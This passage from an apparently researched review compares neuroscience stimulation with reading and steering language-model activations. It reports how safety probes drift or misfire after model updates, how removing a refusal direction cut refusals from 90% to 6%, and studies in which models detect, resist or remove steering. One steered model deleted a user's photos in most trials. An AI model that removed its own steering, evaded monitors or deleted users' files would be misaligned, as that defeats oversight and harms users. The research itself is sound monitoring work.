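A model can also be recurrent while processing a single token, if it passes its activity through the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studied two such models. Ouro runs a stack of 48 layers four times. Huginn has a core of four layers, which the researchers ran sixteen times.

The number of loops a concept needed to appear seemed to depend on the difficulty of the problem. When Ouro was asked about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, its first loop contained only literal associations such as "footwear". "Italy" was readable with the lens from the second loop onwards. For an easier question about the city with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" ranked first by the end of the first loop.

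Wang and Reid first used a single lens that related every loop to the model's final activity, and could read little but punctuation in Ouro's first three loops. When they fitted a separate lens to each loop, they found the concepts that the single lens had missed. A failed readout may therefore be due to an unsuitable decoder rather than missing information.

The original lens failed because Ouro doesn't carry concepts from one loop to the next in the same form. Its developers trained it to make a prediction at the end of every loop, so each loop converts its results into a form suited to choosing a word, and the next loop reconstructs the concepts from that form. The researchers had to repeat their edits in every remaining loop because each loop tended to reconstruct the original content. Similarly, an intact brain hemisphere can restore a planned movement that an experimenter has erased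 from the other.

In Huginn, a concept computed in the second or third pass stayed readable through the last of the sixteen passes. The recurrent state might have preserved the concept, or the model might have recomputed it from the original input, which it receives again at every pass. To test this, Wang and Reid replaced the input partway through with that of a similar prompt and left the recurrent state unchanged. The model switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, including those where they replaced the input only after the twelfth pass. The old answer faded within about two passes.

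Huginn was therefore recomputing the concept from its input, and its state alone held information only briefly. The experimenters who looked for a line attractor in mice ruled out continuing input as an explanation by removing the other animals before stimulating. Any study that finds a concept stays readable for a long time in a recurrent system needs a similar control.

Edits to Huginn's activity also had short-lived effects. Changing only about the last two passes worked as well as changing all of them. In 98% of trials, Wang and Reid could use such edits to redirect concepts that Huginn had computed itself, but Huginn never named an inserted concept in 97 attempts. Ouro could name inserted concepts, which Wang and Reid link to its training to make a prediction after every loop, though the two models also differ in other ways.

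### Turning up most of a layer

Steering can target a model's general performance as well as specific concepts. Mohan and colleagues tried to improve the performance of state-space models by amplifying activity that they believed was limiting it. They broke the weights of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model into simpler components and saw signs of what they called a bottleneck at layer 20, where varied information was passing through a narrow set of parameters.

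They then selected groups of activity in the layer, which they call subspaces, that varied strongly with the input. They multiplied a subspace's activity by 5 if removing it reduced the accuracy of next-word prediction by more than 2%, and by 2 if removing it changed accuracy by less than that. They had chosen these factors by testing a wide range of values on general text.

The intervention raised scores by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, without adjustment for each benchmark. Mamba's accuracy at finding a fact hidden in a long text, for example, rose from 84% to 92%.

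These gains are useful in practice but are weak evidence for a narrow bottleneck, because the procedure selected 668 of 768 subspaces (87%), including some whose removal made little difference. The intervention is closer to amplifying most of a layer than to correcting activity in a few critical places.

Scaling activity also gives no control over content. Multiplying the activity x by a factor g is the same as adding d = (g − 1)x, so the perturbation depends on the activity already present. With a factor of 5, the state (1, 2, 0) becomes (5, 10, 0), and the silent unit stays silent. A researcher can't use scaling to replace Canada with Brazil, or to choose which of two answers a model gives.

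Mohan and colleagues also built a modified version of Mamba to avoid the bottleneck and trained it from scratch. On Pathfinder, a test of long-range processing, it scored 95%, compared with 60% for the original and 74% for the original with amplified activity. They take this to confirm their diagnosis. But they made seven changes at once, including parallel updates at different speeds and some added attention, so the improvement may have little to do with layer 20.

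## How far the comparison between brains and AI systems holds

Brain research is a useful precedent only if recurrent AI systems resemble brains in the ways that make readout and stimulation work. Researchers have far better access to an artificial network than to a brain, which should make AI systems easier to read and steer. But brain stimulation has mostly changed percepts and simple choices, while people who steer AI systems also hope to influence honesty and long-term goals, so the precedent is weaker for those aims.

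### Access

Card and colleagues' speech interface records from 256 electrodes in a brain with about 86 billion neurons. A researcher can record every unit in an artificial network without noise, set any unit to any value, and rerun the same text from the same starting state.

Replaying the same input helps most when effects are small. Suppose a perturbation raises the chance of one answer from 50% to 52%. A monkey makes one choice per trial, so an experimenter would need about 5,000 trials with stimulation and 5,000 without for the difference to reach two standard errors. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so a researcher can run a text once with the perturbation and once without, and compare the probabilities. This measures the effect on only one text, and showing that the effect is general still takes many texts.

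Only people with a model's weights have this access. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, could not directly repeat an experiment on Anthropic's Claude because the model is unavailable outside the company.

### Probes after a model update

A network with frozen weights produces the same activity for the same text, so a probe isn't subject to the drift that affects decoders in cortex. But developers keep changing their models by fine-tuning them (training them further on new examples) and quantising them (storing the weights with fewer bits).

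Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse, then applied them to updated versions of the models. Duan measured the probes' performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores an example of its target category higher than an example from outside it. AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases after quantisation and in 43–54% of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the method. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUC below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable.

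The information had usually survived, since new probes fitted to the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired old probes without labels by running the same texts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activity back to the old. This recovered at least half of the lost performance in all 111 cases that needed repair. Aligning brain recordings without labels is harder because they don't provide such matching pairs of states.

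A large rotation doesn't always hurt a probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to separate harmful from harmless requests. Each base model had two successors, a chat model and a model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger model. In the successors, the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful prompt had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the original probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

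The cosine formula for a rotated code predicts that the probes would keep 82–86% of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts in the reasoning models, but they kept 88–98%. Even the predicted loss would have made the probes only slightly worse at telling the prompts apart. If the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts are 3 standard deviations apart, AUC is 0.98, and shrinking the gap by 15% only lowers it to 0.96.

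The choice of task probably explains part of the difference from Duan's results. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of prompts in which even harmless requests contain alarming words. Duan's XSTest probe was also the most durable of the four, with large drops in 8% of cases, compared with 57% for the probe that detected personal information. But in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), XSTest probes lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 of AUC when the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on refusals. An alternative probe, which describes each state by its similarity to the states produced by a fixed set of reference texts, lost less than 0.05 on average. Those similarities stay the same if an update rotates all the activity together and the researcher recomputes the reference states.

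A probe can fail in practice even when its AUC barely changes, because AUC only measures how the probe ranks examples, and a safety filter also needs a threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then checked them after ordinary public updates to the models. AUC changed by at most 0.0058, but the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, the share rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

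This can happen when an update shifts all the scores together. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that 1% of them exceed lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations puts 15% of harmless prompts over the threshold and leaves the ranking unchanged. A cursor can drift for the same reason when neurons' baseline firing rates change, and the remedy is similar. Shire and Kim could restore the intended 1% false-alarm rate by using stored harmless prompts to reset the threshold.

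Longer training can do more damage to probes. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and undoing a rotation recovered only about half of the drift. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) followed a model through seven rounds of training on new tasks, and attributes more than 96% of the squared change in its activity to changes in direction rather than length. The training method that most changed the model's activity on mathematical text also most improved its predictions on that text. Large drift didn't mean worse performance, as with the mice that kept running the maze well, though these results come from a single training run.

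Duan and Tsatsos both read the residual streams of transformers. Their results don't show how long a probe of a recurrent state would last.

### Steering after further training

Steering seems to transfer between models less well than probing. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used linear maps to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment from one model to another. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance performance, while transferred steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 model pairs. Within a model, the best steering direction was closer than the best probe to the difference between two averages. Haufe and colleagues' distinction between decoder weights and activation patterns gives reason to expect such a gap.

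Vectors also transfer partially between versions of one model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), researchers trained steering vectors that improved mathematical performance. Vectors from an instruction-tuned or mathematical version gave base models 28–74% of the improvement they got from their own vectors.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built the steering into the weights before training the model further. To remove a direction d of length 1 from the activity h, they subtract the part of h that lies along it:

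h′ = h − d(d·h).

With d = (1, 0), the activity (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Layers add to the residual stream through a linear projection, so making the same subtraction in that projection's weights has the same effect permanently. Glass and colleagues removed the direction for refusal from three models and weakened it in two others. On average, the five models went from refusing 90% of harmful requests to refusing 6%.

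They then trained the models on ordinary data. After supervised training on example answers, about 0.1% of which were refusals, the models refused 61% of harmful requests. After reinforcement learning, they refused only 7%, but the dataset was different, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning disrupts steering less than supervised training does.

Further training had undone only 0.4% of the weight edit on average, even though much of the refusal had come back. The models must have recovered it in another way, much as monkeys compensated when LIP was silenced. A developer therefore can't confirm that steering still works by checking that the edit is still there.

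### What brain stimulation has changed

Most of the brain experiments altered what an animal perceived at that moment or which target it chose. Experiments on the hypothalamus also altered motivational states such as aggression. None of these experiments changed a plan that spans days, or made an animal or person more truthful. Even producing a specific percept is still difficult, and *Solving the problem of inception* (2026) identifies a fundamental unsolved problem in explaining how microstimulation produces particular experiences of touch or vision.

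The closest result on honesty used a much cruder method. Maréchal and colleagues (2017) passed a weak current through the scalp over the right prefrontal cortex, and people cheated less in a game where they could earn money by misreporting dice rolls. Changing one kind of choice under one temptation falls well short of making people honest in general.

Treatment for depression comes closest to changing a lasting disposition. Scangos and colleagues (2021) worked with one woman whose depression had resisted other treatments. Over ten days of testing with temporary electrodes, they found a signal in the amygdala that tracked her symptoms and a site near the ventral striatum where stimulation relieved them. They then implanted a device that stimulated this site for a few seconds whenever the amygdala signal was high. Her symptoms improved quickly, and the improvement lasted for months.

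The published treatment results include no sham period, in which the device delivers no current but the patient doesn't know this. Expectation or natural recovery might therefore explain some of the improvement. Larger studies have mostly used continuous stimulation, at various sites. Nine of ten patients in Alagapan and colleagues' study (2023) responded within 24 weeks, but that study had no control group either.

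Controlled trials of brain stimulation for depression have given mixed results. Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017) implanted electrodes in 90 patients and randomly assigned them to real or sham stimulation. After six months, 20% of the treated group and 17% of the sham group had responded. Bergfeld and colleagues (2016) first adjusted the stimulation for each of 25 patients, ten of whom responded. Sixteen of the 25 then had periods of real and sham stimulation in random order. Their depression scores averaged 13.6 with real stimulation and 23.1 with sham (higher is worse). Adjusting the settings for each patient may explain why this trial succeeded, but the two trials also targeted different brain areas. In an August 2026 review, Mavrych and colleagues still called for placebo-controlled trials.

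The best evidence that stimulation can change a lasting disposition is promising but limited. It also comes from people who wanted the change and could tell their doctors whether it was working.

### How language models react to steering

Unlike a patient who wants treatment, an AI system with other aims might resist steering if it could tell that someone was steering it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activity, then asked what they noticed. Singh and colleagues could not repeat this experiment directly. The Claude models sometimes recognised an injection before it had influenced any text from which they could have inferred it, then named the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) puts the success rate of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1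 at about 20%, with almost no false alarms.

Open models also seem to detect injections, but in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) they often guessed the wrong concept. A model's reports may also understate what its activity contains. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of the injection inside open models, but these signs faded in the final layers. Training can make detection far more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a study in which lightly fine-tuned models detected steering with up to 95.5% accuracy. According to *Steering Awareness* (2025), such training redirects a pathway the model already has.

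Singh and colleagues doubt that the reports show models monitoring their own activity. A model might detect only that something is unusual, in which case it could still react to steering but would also react to strange prompts. To test this, the researchers added trials in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept and nothing was injected. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classified these trials as injections. Even when the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, they couldn't reliably tell the two manipulations apart.

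Steering can also have large effects that a model doesn't report. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected a "pain" direction into models while they worked on neutral tasks. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials, although probes could distinguish the injected pain from injected sadness with 98–100% accuracy. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, this model deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials with the pain direction and 16–29% with the sadness direction. The label "pain" may be too specific, because in another test the direction produced self-critical text and no words for physical pain. After training, smaller models reported the state perfectly on new tasks, so the information was available to them.

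Some models return to their task despite steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards an unrelated one. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of body positions, said it had made a mistake, and gave a better explanation. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, while four smaller models did so in under 1%. Adding an instruction to get back on track after going off-topic raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate to 14.8%.

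The model seems to have been reacting mostly to its own words. When McKenzie and colleagues gave it an off-topic opening without steering, it corrected itself in 7–13.5% of responses, compared with 2–3% under steering. But once a steered model had corrected itself, it stayed on topic better than the preceding on-topic text could fully explain.

A model can resist steering without detecting it. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that successive layers pull a perturbed state back towards patterns that occur naturally, and that steering works when it pushes the state into a different basin. The attractors that restore a mouse's planned movement after a laser disrupts it would behave similarly, and researchers don't treat this recovery as evidence that the mouse detected the laser.

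A model can also act against steering when researchers give it the means. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, gave OLMo-2-32B tools to adjust its own steering without telling it what the adjustment did. The model removed steering towards negative emotional states more often than steering in random directions, and did so more often as the steering got stronger. It didn't tend to add positive steering. They tested only this model with the tools, which gave it an easy way to remove the steering that a deployed system might not have.

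### Whether AI researchers should borrow from neuroscience

Zou and colleagues (2023) based representation engineering on the view that patterns across a whole population explain cognition better than single neurons and their connections do. Population decoding in brains supports using such patterns to read a system, but Katz and colleagues' results in LIP show that a clear population signal may matter little for behaviour. Supporters of representation engineering can answer that steering experiments test causation directly. If so, the case for the method rests on those experiments rather than on a precedent from brains.

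Vilas and colleagues (2024) mainly want interpretability research to adopt cognitive neuroscience's standards of explanation. They argue that the field faces problems that cognitive neuroscientists have debated for decades, such as how to connect a mechanism to the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Even with good data, a causal effect can mislead researchers about function, as with the radio transistor. The standards are therefore relevant to AI even if neuroscientists developed many of their methods to cope with scarce and noisy data, a problem AI researchers don't have.

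*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault et al., 2024) considers borrowing methods for interpretability, but also building AI systems that imitate the brain's representations or architecture, and training them on brain recordings. This might strengthen the comparison with brains, since its fourth premise would become a design goal. But human brains also produce deception and cruelty, so a system could closely resemble one without being safe. Defenders of the roadmap would have to identify which features of brains support good behaviour and copy those.

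Jonas and Kording (2017) give the best-known reason for doubt. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a simple microprocessor, while it ran three video games. They could record every transistor and disable any of them. Disabling some transistors stopped only one of the games. Each of these transistors performs a basic operation with no special connection to that game, so it would be a mistake to call them the transistors for that game. The analyses found structure in the data but didn't reveal how the processor works.

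Engineers designed the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied around discrete logic, so it may be a poor stand-in for a trained network or a brain, where many units vary together. Steering a system also requires less knowledge than understanding it. Salzman and colleagues could bias a monkey's judgement of motion without knowing how the monkey reached its decision. Still, Jonas and Kording had nearly the same complete access to their chip that AI researchers have to their models, and their analyses gave misleading results.

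### What "brain-like" could mean

Whether an AI system is brain-like enough for the argument depends on the kind of similarity.

| | Brains | Recurrent language models |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Nonlinear feedback within and between areas | In Mamba, a linear state update whose matrices depend on the input |
| Learning | Synapses change while the animal behaves | Weights normally change only during training |
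| Motivation | Dedicated circuits for drives such as aggression and mating | Tendencies that emerge from training on text and feedback |

Recurrence affects how long a perturbation lasts. In any linear recurrent system, biological or artificial, a perturbation d becomes Aᵏd after k steps, where A is the state-transition matrix. This formula doesn't show whether the system uses the direction d to make decisions. Brains can also restore an erased state through nonlinear attractors. Mamba's state update can't do this within a single layer if the inputs stay the same, because it is linear in the state, though the rest of the network may restore the content.

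A monkey can learn to compensate for a perturbation from one session to the next, whereas a language model with frozen weights carries nothing over to a new conversation. Steering that works on a given text today will therefore work on it tomorrow, unless developers keep training the model while they steer it.

Experimenters could influence aggression in mice because they knew which part of the hypothalamus to target. Nobody has found a comparably dedicated site for goals in a language model, but training can link a model's internal states to its choices. Berg and Kaiser steered models towards positive or negative emotional states while they processed text about one of two imaginary zones, switched the steering off, and asked which zone they preferred. In OLMo-2-32B, the steering hardly influenced this choice before the model was trained on preferences but clearly did afterwards.

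The effect was about as large when the text described another person's visit to the zone. The model therefore seems to have stored the emotion as a fact about the place that could inform anyone's choice, rather than as a memory of its own feelings there.
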